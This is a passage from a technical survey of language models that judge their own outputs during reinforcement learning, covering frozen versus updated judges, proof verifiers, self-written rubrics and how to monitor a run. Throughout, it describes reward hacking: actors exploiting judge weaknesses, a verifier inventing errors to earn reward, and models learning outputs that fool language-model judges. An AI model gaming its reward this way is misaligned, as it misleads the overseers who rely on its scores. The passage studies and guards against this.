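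A frozen judge also goes out of date as the actor changes. The correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. Chen and Pan updated the judge on its own labels between five rounds of training. Each update helped for a while, but the best correlation in a round fell from 0.50 to 0.19. These figures come from image models and will not carry over exactly to text, but text models should face the same trade-off between a shared judge that can drift and a frozen one that becomes outdated.

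*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) makes a theoretical case for sharing one network among the actor, judge and editor of a planning system. With separate models, the actor can use all its parameters to exploit the judge. With a shared network, the proof allows only changes that leave the judge and editor unaffected. If training the judge and editor constrains every direction in the shared weights, only the actor's small output layer remains free to change. The argument holds for small changes, and it rules out by assumption the failure that Chen and Pan observed, in which updates to the actor alter the judge. It therefore supports sharing only if the judge's training is strong enough to keep its judgments stable.

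A similar risk arises when a judge and its checker share a model. *RecurSE* (2026) trains a judge that answers yes or no to each criterion, and a synchronized copy of the judge checks its judgments. If the checker also answered yes or no, training the judge to say yes more often would do the same to the checker, and the reward would rise without better judging. *RecurSE* has the checker give a score from 0 to 4 instead. Different formats don't fully solve the problem, because Meta-Rewarding's judge and meta-judge already had them and the preference for high scores still grew.

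At the other extreme, *UnifiedPlayers* (2026), a method for models that use tools, gives each role its own parameters and reward. It trains one role at a time and treats the outputs of the others as fixed. Separate parameters prevent one role's update from changing another's weights, but they require storing and training several models and rule out transfer between the tasks. According to the paper, this method does not guarantee steady improvement either.

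Chen and Pan's remedy lies between these designs. The judge shares the generator's weights for the first 250 steps and then stays fixed, while outside scorers rate about one image in sixteen. This did better than having an outside judge rate every image, on two image benchmarks and with two generators. The equivalent for a language model's self-improvement loop would be to save a copy of the model after early judge training, use it to label responses, and replace it only when a newer judge does better on a fixed test with trusted labels.

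## Tying the judge's training to answers that can be checked

Trusted labels can reveal when a judge has drifted, and they can also correct it. Response training usually includes some prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. A program can label the actor's responses to these prompts with almost no extra work. The loop can train the judge on those labels while the actor trains, then use the judge on prompts without checkable answers.

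Meta-Rewarding did not train its judge against answers that can be checked, so the model's own bias toward high scores shaped the judge. J1 rewards its judge for verdicts that match known labels, but its training ends before any actor learns from the judge. In a continuing loop, the labels come from the current actor's responses, so they can also cover weaknesses in the judge that the actor has only just begun to exploit.

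In the earlier notation, where a score is $q + b + e$, training on outside labels can reduce $b$, the error that the judge makes every time. It can do this directly only on tasks that have such labels. Anyone who uses the judge on open-ended prompts is assuming that $b$ shrinks there too.

### Updating the reward model in every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained small actors on mathematics together with a separate reward model of 1.5 billion parameters. The reward model reads the question, the reference answer and one response, and outputs the probability that the response is correct, without writing any reasoning. Before the joint training, it learned from 58,700 responses by 11 language models. The researchers labeled these automatically and kept a label only if Qwen3-4B, a small language model, agreed with Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and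 compares it with the reference.

1. The actor writes 16 responses to each problem.
2. The reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the actor.
3. Math-Verify looks for correct responses, and the loop picks one of them at random as the positive example.
4. A copy of the original actor rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again until Math-Verify rejects the result.
5. The reward model trains to score the correct response above the rewritten one. If the loop finds no valid pair for a problem, it skips that problem.

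The loop uses Math-Verify to pick positive examples because its approvals are reliable. On a test set, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct. But it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, which Hong and colleagues attribute to answers in formats it could not parse. Its rejections are therefore much less reliable, and only 72% of them were right. Step 4 relies on a rejection, but the error rate there is probably lower, because the negative example is a rewrite of a response whose format Math-Verify had just parsed.

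The table shows the average of five mathematics benchmarks for two actors.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated in every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores. For the Qwen actor with the frozen reward model, the paper gives an average of 38.9, which does not match the five scores it reports. With either figure, training against the frozen reward model left the actor much worse than no training. The frozen model's rewards rose to almost 1.0 as the actor's accuracy collapsed, which is a clear case of reward hacking. When the reward model was updated, the rewards stayed around 0.5.

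The frozen reward model scored 89.4% on the fixed test set, and the updated one stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The updates hardly changed test accuracy, yet they determined whether the training worked. A fixed test contains other models' responses, so it doesn't include the tricks that this actor discovers. Someone choosing by test score alone would have had little reason to prefer the updated reward model.

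The lead over Math-Verify alone is only about half a point for each actor, and Hong and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs. The updated reward model adds little when a simple rule can check the answer. It also cannot help when no rule exists, because it needs a reference answer as input. Ordinary reward models without the reference scored between 47% and 53% on the same test set, which has equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses.

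### Checking proofs and checking the checker

A proof has no final answer to check against an answer key, and a correct final answer can come from flawed reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to assess the argument itself. Their system has a *verifier* (the judge), a *generator* (the actor), and a *meta-verifier* that checks the verifier's assessments.

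The researchers collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, mostly from competitions, and had a DeepSeek model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the errors it finds, and gives a score on the same scale. If it predicts $s'$ and the expert's score is $s$, it earns

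$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that its output has the right format.

This reward leaves a loophole for flawed proofs. The verifier can earn full marks by predicting a low score and inventing an error to justify it. Self-Taught Evaluators had the same weakness, since its filter checked only the verdict. Shao and colleagues had experts rate a set of the verifier's assessments and trained the meta-verifier on those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became

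$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the terms multiply, a correct score earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the assessment a 0.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting the score. The meta-verifier supplied both the quality figures and the training reward, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write assessments that the meta-verifier scores highly. Expert ratings before and after this training would have been a better measure.

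This form of meta-judging still has two advantages over Meta-Rewarding. The meta-verifier learned from expert ratings instead of relying on the model's untrained preferences. Its task is also narrower, because it can check the proof for a specific reported error instead of deciding which of two assessments is better overall.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The generator begins as a copy of the verifier and then trains to write proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same output tended to declare it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof $Y$ and an assessment $Z$ of that proof, and earns

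$$R = R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z)\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

Here $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$ is the meta-verification score for the self-assessment. The table shows worked examples with the correct format and a full meta-verification score.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
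|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports a fatal error in its proof and nothing if it denies the error. Writing fatally flawed proofs and reporting the errors is still a poor strategy, because a proof with only minor errors earns twice as much, even with an inflated self-score. The generator does best by finding and fixing errors before it finishes.

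However, the reward does not teach the generator to express doubt. Suppose that a proof is either right, with probability $p$, or fatally flawed. Claiming a 1 earns an average of $0.24p$ from the self-assessment, claiming a 0 earns $0.24(1-p)$, and claiming a 0.5 earns 0.12 regardless of $p$. Either 1 or 0 is therefore always at least as good as 0.5, so the generator learns to give the more likely verdict, even if it is only slightly more likely.

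"Honest" also means agreeing with the verifier, so if both the generator and the verifier overlook an error, the generator still earns the full reward. Meta-Rewarding has the same problem of shared errors, and the expert labels limit it here only as far as the verifier learned from them.

### When the automatic labels took over

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check, and the verifier needed new labeled examples. Shao and colleagues first sped up human labeling by giving annotators several of the verifier's assessments, and later automated the labeling.

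1. The verifier writes $n$ independent assessments of a proof.
2. For each assessment that reports an error, the model makes $m$ meta-verification checks. The assessment counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. The procedure looks at the assessments with the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no assessment contains a confirmed error, the proof gets a 1.
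5. In all other cases, the proof goes to an expert or drops out.

In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human annotation completely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate.

Repeated checking helps when the verifier catches an error only some of the time. If one assessment has a 20% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one of eight independent assessments catches it is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. If the verifier never notices a certain type of error, extra assessments don't help, and a proof with no other errors enters the training data with a perfect score of 1. A builder who copies this procedure should keep sending experts a random sample of all proofs, including those that scored 1, because the procedure refers only disputed proofs to them.

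The results suggest that the final model could check competition proofs quite reliably with enough computation. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems it usually identified the real errors in its proofs.

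That is direct evidence about judging, checked against experts, but it covers only 24 problems. On a separate set of 91 problems, graded by its own verifier, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the time. This comparison is less convincing because the generator had trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier and the other two models had not. The experiments also don't include a generator trained without meta-verification or one trained against a frozen verifier, so they don't show how much meta-verification or updating the verifier contributed.

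### Letting the model write the criteria

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, use answer keys to decide which criteria are worth applying. One model solves mathematics problems and writes the criteria used to reward its reasoning. The human input is 17,000 problems with known answers. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on outputs from a stronger teacher, because small models did not reliably follow the instructions for both roles.

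1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. Under a different prompt, the model reads the problem and one of the solutions and writes a list of criteria for good reasoning. Each criterion has a weight, which can be negative.
3. A separate, frozen model decides whether each solution meets each criterion.
4. A criterion counts as valid if meeting it has a correlation of more than 0.2 with a correct final answer across the solutions to that problem. A criterion that every solution meets, or none does, drops out.
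5. Each solution earns 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a score between 0 and 1 for how well its reasoning meets the valid criteria.
6. Each list of criteria earns the share of its criteria that are valid, plus 1 for the right format.

Both rewards update the same weights. A correct solution always gets a reward of at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so meeting the criteria can never make up for a wrong answer. This limits reward hacking in a way that a reward based on criteria alone does not.

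The test for valid criteria is lenient. Suppose 8 of 16 solutions are correct, and a meaningless criterion happens to apply to 8 of them. It passes, with a correlation above 0.2, if at least five of the eight solutions it applies to are correct, which happens by chance 31% of the time. Such a criterion does little harm to the solver, because the correlation is measured on the same solutions that the criterion then rewards, so its rewards still favor correct solutions, though imperfectly. But the criteria writer also earns a reward for it, so part of its training signal is random.

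Sheng and colleagues trained a model on the criteria scores alone, without the reward for correct answers. Its accuracy still improved, while a model trained with random rewards did not improve. They conclude that the model's own criteria provide a meaningful signal. As defined, however, the method still uses the answer key to select which criteria count, so information about correct answers reaches the model through this filter. Random criteria that had passed the same filter would have been a more informative control than random rewards.

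The next table shows averages of the published scores. The mathematics column covers three competition tests, and the last column covers four sets of questions in science, engineering and medicine.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reward for answers only | 46.4 | 38.8 |
| 4B, with self-written criteria | 47.3 | 39.6 |
| 8B, reward for answers only | 50.6 | 44.2 |
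| 8B, with self-written criteria | 52.4 | 45.1 |

All four gains from the criteria are small, between 0.8 and 1.8 points. The reward for correct answers had already raised the 8B model's mathematics average by 13 points over the fine-tuned starting model. Two of the mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, and the table reports one run per method, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The criteria seemed to improve. Their average correlation with correct answers rose during training with the reward for valid criteria. Without that reward, the correlation stayed flat and the solver met the criteria more and more easily. But a criterion can predict correct answers just by describing the solution to one particular problem. Under one published criterion, the solver should avoid "tangential explorations" after checking a certain interval and focus on adding up the count. That may be good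 advice for this problem, but it is little help in recognizing good reasoning in general.

### Judging open-ended responses with the same model

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, applies the idea to prompts without checkable answers. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the model as a critic on a mix of open and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to an open-ended prompt and ranks them itself by comparing them in pairs.

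The critic applies three kinds of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone. A second set guards against known forms of reward hacking, for example by forbidding responses that open by praising the question or that explain why they are good. Human annotators wrote additional rubrics for some kinds of prompts.

In the same training run, the model answers prompts with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and coding tasks. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with the current actor's responses to these prompts. According to Moonshot, this grounds the critic's more subjective judgments in verifiable data and improves its judgment on tasks whose answers can't be clearly checked. The published description does not explain how the results become training examples for the critic.

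Moonshot reported results for the finished model's responses. Kimi K2 won 54.5% of comparisons on the hard prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard and 85.0% on its creative writing prompts, and it ranked fifth in human voting on the LMSYS Arena in July 2025. These results are good, but they reflect the whole training process. They include no comparison with a critic that stopped learning after the preference data, so they don't show that the verifiable tasks improved the critic's judgment.

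Moonshot also acknowledges that its rubrics may teach the model to sound more certain than it should, because they discourage disclaimers and reward clear, direct answers. Checking mathematics answers would not necessarily correct this. If a justified "I might be wrong" counts as a flaw under the rubric, a critic that applies the rubric more accurately will penalize such caveats more consistently.

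A year later, DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described a similar design for its largest models. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model with a numerical output. Instead, the actor judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to respond. According to the report, this makes scoring more robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. The report gives no figures for how well the model judges. The judge is trained on rubric-guided data and, unlike Kimi K2's, isn't tied to answer keys.

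Large developers use models as their own judges, which shows the method is workable at scale. However, the published results do not separate the effect of the judge's training from the effects of everything else that went into these models.

### Does the judging skill carry over?

| System | Who judges | What corrects the judge | Main human input | What was measured about judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
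| Cooper | A separate reward model | Answer pairs that Math-Verify has checked | Reference answers | Accuracy on a fixed mathematics test |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A verifier, and later the generator as well | Expert scores, then automatic labels | Expert ratings of proofs and assessments | Meta-verifier's ratings, and expert grading of the final proofs |
| Self-evolving rubrics | A frozen model, using the actor's criteria | Correlation with correct answers | Answer keys | Correlation of the criteria with correct answers |
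| Kimi K2 | The actor | Results on verifiable prompts | Preference data and rubrics | Nothing separate from the responses |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The actor | Reinforcement learning with rubrics | A small set of annotations | No figures in the description |

None of the measurements in the last column tests whether a judge corrected on checkable tasks became better at judging open-ended responses. Sheng and colleagues tested their model in other subjects, but those questions also have answer keys, and the tests measured how well it solved problems, not how well it judged answers. They say the effect outside verifiable tasks is unknown. Hong and colleagues say their method is limited by its dependence on clear correctness criteria.

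The closest tests of this approach used judges trained before any loop began. Training on mathematics pairs alone improved EvalPlanner on Chat Hard. It improved Wang and colleagues' judge on safety but not on Chat Hard. The two experiments used different seed models, algorithms and mathematics problems, so it is unclear why their Chat Hard results differ. Both still show that training on right and wrong answers can improve judging outside mathematics.

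Even those tests have fairly clear right answers. Chat Hard mostly tests whether the judge can pick the response that follows the instruction, and the safety section tests whether it can tell when a model should have refused. Agreement with human votes on ordinary chat responses is a harder test of transfer, and J1 70B hardly improved on it, even though four fifths of its training pairs came from WildChat instead of mathematics. On this evidence, transfer is likely for judging errors of fact, logic and instruction following, but doubtful for judging tone, style and taste.

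This pattern makes sense if the judge's persistent error $b$ has several sources. A judge that overlooks false claims will overlook them in both mathematics solutions and essays, so correcting this error on one should help with the other. But a judge that prefers a formal tone will seldom lose reward for that preference on mathematics problems, because tone rarely decides which answer is correct.

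Training on checkable tasks can bias the judge. If longer solutions are more often correct in the mathematics data, the judge learns to favor length and may then reward padding in an essay. Developers can reduce this risk by pairing correct and incorrect responses of similar length.

### Using the judge where the check is missing

Transfer is easier when the task stays the same and only the check is no longer available. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a critic reads a web page's requirements and source code and looks for faults without running the page. During training, a browser runs the page and records which requirements it meets. The critic is first rewarded for telling satisfied requirements from violated ones, and later also for critiques that lead to a better page. This order keeps it from learning to give suggestions before it can diagnose faults. The transfer is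 less ambitious than Kimi K2's because every page could in principle still be run.

A judge that performs well in tests can still fail as a reward. *RLVP* (2026) compares fixed rules with a critic for detecting when an agent breaks a rule on its way to a result. The critic is the same model as the agent. In one setting, where every attempt at the task failed, training with a simple rule reliably improved the agent. The critic caught every violation that the rule caught, but training on its verdicts had no effect. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so changes in the critic during training were not the cause. The paper attributes the failure to the critic's false alarms, which occurred at a rate of about 6%.

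A 6% false-alarm rate can matter a lot when violations are rare. Suppose that 5% of steps break a rule. A critic that flags all of them, plus 6% of the other 95%, raises false alarms on 5.7% of all steps, so more than half of its penalties go to correct behavior. Recall, the share of violations that the critic catches, does not reveal this problem.

*RLVP* also tested cases that no simple rule can cover, which is where a loop would most need a judge. The critic was useful for detecting violations in these cases after the fact, but it collapsed when used as a training reward. It could also barely detect violations of rules that depend on earlier steps, such as reading a file before overwriting it, and larger critics did no better. These critics had not had the kind of judge training described above, so the results don't rule out that such training would help. They suggest using a direct check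 wherever one exists and reserving the judge for the remaining prompts.

Better judging may also fall short because the criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. With weak verifiers, the models raised their scores without improving according to a stronger panel of models from other families. Stronger verifiers reduced this exploitation considerably but did not end it. Even then, the trained models' responses became more complete but less factually correct, less concise, less relevant and worse overall.

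The likely reason is that a rubric mostly lists things a good answer should contain, so a model can satisfy it by adding material, even if some of it is false or irrelevant. The study's reference panel also consists of language models, though the researchers calibrated it against experts on individual criteria. If the finding holds, even perfect transfer of checking skill would solve only part of the problem, because the judge would accurately apply a rubric that leaves out what matters.

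When answers can't be checked, the alternative is to reward the judge for its effect on the response. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics whose feedback the actor uses to revise a response. One of the rewards is 1 if the revision is better than the original, 0.5 if the two are about equal, and 0 if it is worse. It favors critiques that improve the response over those that merely sound convincing. But another language model compares the two versions, so any bias in that model affects the reward.

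A builder could test whether the skill carries over by taking two copies of the critic after the preference training, keeping one frozen, and updating the other on the actor's responses to verifiable prompts. Both copies and human judges would then evaluate the same pairs of open-ended responses from the current actor. If the two critics disagree on 15% of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is at most $\sqrt{0.15/2000}$, or about 0.9 points, so a true gain of three points would be easy to detect. Separate results for factual errors and style would show which part of the skill had transferred.

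## Testing whether a better judge trains better responses

A judge helps a self-improvement loop only if it trains a better actor, and a benchmark score does not show that it will. EvalPlanner did well on judge benchmarks, but Saha and colleagues did not train an actor with it and left its use as a reward model to future work. To test whether a better judge trains a better actor, researchers have to train the same actor against different judges and have a separate rater compare the responses.

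### Judge accuracy and the actor's improvement

Benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of a judge's performance when the judge only has to pick among finished responses. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from one fixed model, and their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

A reward model's benchmark score is a much weaker guide to training. The same study used each of 17 reward models to train an actor with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The least accurate reward models produced weaker actors, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results. Some of the highest-scoring ones did worse. The paper attributes this to differences from the actor in base model or training prompts.

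Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models and averaged three runs per combination. Another reward model stood in for true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the weak correlation, because the main comparison measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts. With only 13 reward models, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.3, but a strong correlation should still have been visible.

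Meta-Rewarding's trial of an outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, is a single case and harder to interpret. After round 1, the actor trained with Starling had a lower length-controlled win rate than the one trained with the model's own judgments (24.63% against 27.85%). However, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does not report Starling's accuracy on the tests used for the other judges, so it is unclear whether the more accurate judge trained the weaker actor. The paper also cites SPPO, a similar iterative method that starts from the same seed model and uses an outside reward model. SPPO reached 38.77%, less than a point below Meta-Rewarding's final result, which shows that an outside judge can work.

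### Which judging errors do harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but training does not. Shang and colleagues analyzed a simplified actor that chooses among a fixed set of responses to one prompt. If the responses share no features, the raw score $s(y)$ that determines the probability of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the actor's average reward. A response therefore gains ground quickly if it is already common and scores above average.

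Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a decent one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The decent response's raw score grows at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24, or about 0.37, while the excellent one's grows at only 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014. The actor therefore first learns to give the decent response, and may keep giving it for a long time. A judge that wrongly gave the decent response a −1 would be less accurate, but it would train the actor directly towards the excellent one.

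Developers can't count on a judge's mistakes happening to help training. A wrong score does the most harm when it lifts a bad response above the actor's average and the actor already writes that kind of response fairly often. Misranking two bad responses does little harm if both stay below the average. Shang and colleagues therefore used an adjusted accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the actor's average. It usually correlated better with the actor's improvement than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak.

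DPO has a similar property. If the judge reverses the label on a pair, the gradient of the loss changes by

$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that is really better. The size and direction of this change depend on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can train an actor differently. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, offer this as a possible explanation for their results, though they did not measure the gradients.

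### Training against off-the-shelf and trained judges

Raychev and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether judge training helps. They used Qwen3 models as actors and judges for writing short stories. In each step, the actor wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers trained the actor with DPO on the pairs with a clear winner.

The researchers fine-tuned verdict-only judges to name the better story without giving reasons, and used GRPO to train reasoning judges to think first. A larger judge rated the actors' stories throughout training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table shows the ratings of a 4B actor trained against four 4B judges.

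| Judge | Peak | Step 450 | Step 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, off the shelf | 476 | – | – |
| Verdict only, trained | 961 | – | – |
| Reasoning, off the shelf | 542 | 414 | 542 |
| Reasoning, trained | 803 | 577 | 501 |

Training the judge raised the actor's peak in both cases. The 485-point gap between the two verdict-only judges means the larger judge would prefer the better actor's story about 94% of the time.

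The rating of the actor under the trained reasoning judge fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the score from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This decline is much clearer than the final order of the two actors. The actor under the untrained judge finished ahead at 542, but that is not solid evidence that the untrained judge was better in the long run, because this actor had been 163 points behind ten steps earlier and step 460 was its best reading.

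The larger judge is also not an independent rater, because the smaller judges were trained to predict its verdicts, which later decided the ratings. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned it on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories, with Reddit votes as labels, and then used it to label the smaller judges' training data. The experiment shows that a judge that agrees more closely with a target can move the actor towards that target, at least for a while. It does not show that people would prefer the stories. The larger judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out human stories, but nobody measured its agreement with people on the actors' stories.

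### When the more accurate judge trains a worse actor

At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the trained reasoning judge was more accurate than the trained verdict-only judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet training with the verdict-only judge led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, by an average of 126 points across all eight. Scores also fell less from peak to end with the verdict-only judge, by an average of 60 points compared with 130 for the reasoning judge.

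This result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the larger judge is itself a verdict-only model that may share tendencies with the smaller ones. In a follow-up, another Qwen3 model compared stories from the best snapshots in two of the settings. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference.

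Comparing versions of a single judge avoids the difference in method. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps of its training and trained an actor against each version. The judge's accuracy on the fixed set rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250 version produced the better actor. This is a single ablation, so the difference between the actors could partly reflect variation between runs, but it is still a good reason to keep earlier versions of a judge.

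Judge size was a more reliable predictor, at least for verdict-only judges. With a 4B actor, the actor's peak rating rose from 1,488 under a 4B judge to 1,549 under an 8B judge and 1,719 under a 14B judge. These ratings come from a different pool of comparisons, so they do not match those in the table. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found even larger differences between judges that looked alike on a fixed test. Two 4B reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 85.1 for agreement with a reference judge, where 100 is perfect. Actors trained against the first earned high marks from the reference judge, while those trained against the second improved only by their own judge's scores. A 14B verdict-only judge with written rubrics agreed with the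 reference more closely, at 89.7, but its actors also ended in reward hacking. The first group's high marks were misleading too, because those actors had learned to write outputs that fool language-model judges, including the reference judge.

### Why a fixed test misses the errors that matter

A fixed test contains responses sampled before training began. Training then makes the actor produce more of whatever the judge overrates. A type of error that is almost absent from the test can therefore dominate the actor's later output.

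This effect can be large. Under the RLHF objective, the best model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a common factor. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that the judge overrates, so that it scores one point above all the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of writing such a response grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so 96% of the best model's responses contain the trick. A test with 1,000 ordinary responses would contain about one example, and fixing that error would raise the judge's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

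Real training usually stops well before the optimum, and an actor can't exploit a trick it never samples, so early results can look good even with a flawed judge. A stronger actor or a longer run may therefore need a better judge. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with the 4B reasoning judge, the 4B actor peaked around step 320 and the 8B actor around step 130, while the two smaller actors were still near their peaks at the end. The larger actors may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, although the experiment does not establish the cause.

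Cooper's frozen reward model failed in the same way. It was accurate on a fixed test, but the actor trained with it collapsed. The remedy is to measure the judge's accuracy on the current actor's responses.

### Measuring the judge while the actor trains

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics against a weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. The Flash model never trained on the answer key, but the researchers used the key to check the judge throughout the run.

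They define reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth as training goes on. Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The judge accepts $TP$ right answers and $FP$ wrong ones, and it rejects $TN$ wrong answers and $FN$ right ones. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

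The next table shows why this is more informative than the reward. The figures are invented, and the actor gets 750 of 1,000 answers right in both rows.

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 700 of 750 | 75 of 250 | 77.5% | 87.5% | 0.66 |
| Late | 745 of 750 | 200 of 250 | 94.5% | 79.5% | 0.37 |

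The reward rises by 17 points although the actor has not improved. The judge's accuracy falls by only 8 points because most answers are right and the judge is correct to accept them, but the MCC falls by almost half.

In Kenton and colleagues' baseline run, the reward rose while the judge's MCC and the actor's accuracy both fell. The judge was frozen, so it must have become less reliable because the actor's solutions changed. When a second role of the same model argued against each solution before the judge decided, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. The actor's accuracy peaked at 74.7% in this setup, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward.

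The MCC has a drawback for monitoring because it also depends on how often the actor is right. If the early judge in the table kept the same error rates but the actor improved to 95% right answers, the MCC would fall from 0.66 to 0.46. A builder should log the two error rates as well, because a rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts is a warning sign even when the MCC is hard to interpret.

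### A procedure for monitoring a run

Before the run, the builder sets aside about 500 prompts with checkable answers, about 200 open-ended prompts, and a fixed set of older responses with trusted labels. None of this material enters training. The builder also saves the starting actor and judge.

After every round, the current actor writes four new responses to each checkable prompt and one to each open-ended prompt. The log then needs these quantities:

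1. **Reward.** Record the judge's average score on the new responses and on the fixed older ones.
2. **Correctness.** Record the share of right answers on the checkable prompts.
3. **Judge errors.** Record the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, the share of right answers it rejects, and the MCC. For a judge that only ranks, take pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same prompt and count how often it prefers the right one. Repeat the measurement on the fixed older responses.
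4. **Open-ended quality.** People compare the new responses with those of an earlier saved actor without knowing which is which. A model can do part of this work if it comes from another family and supplied none of the judge's training labels.
5. **Ties.** *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) defines two useful rates: the share of response pairs within a group that receive the same reward, and the share of groups in which every response does. For these, sample groups as large as those in training. If four of eight responses get a 4 and four get a 5, 12 of the 28 pairs are tied, but the group still teaches the actor something.
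6. **Order.** For a pairwise judge, record how often the verdict changes when the responses swap places.
7. **Form.** Record average length and the share of responses with the same opening line, and have a person read a few dozen of the highest-scoring responses.

Reading the responses matters because a model can get a high rating even when its style is narrow. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the best-rated snapshot under the verdict-only judge began with the same line.

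These quantities point to different failures, and each calls for a different response:

| What the log shows | Likely failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
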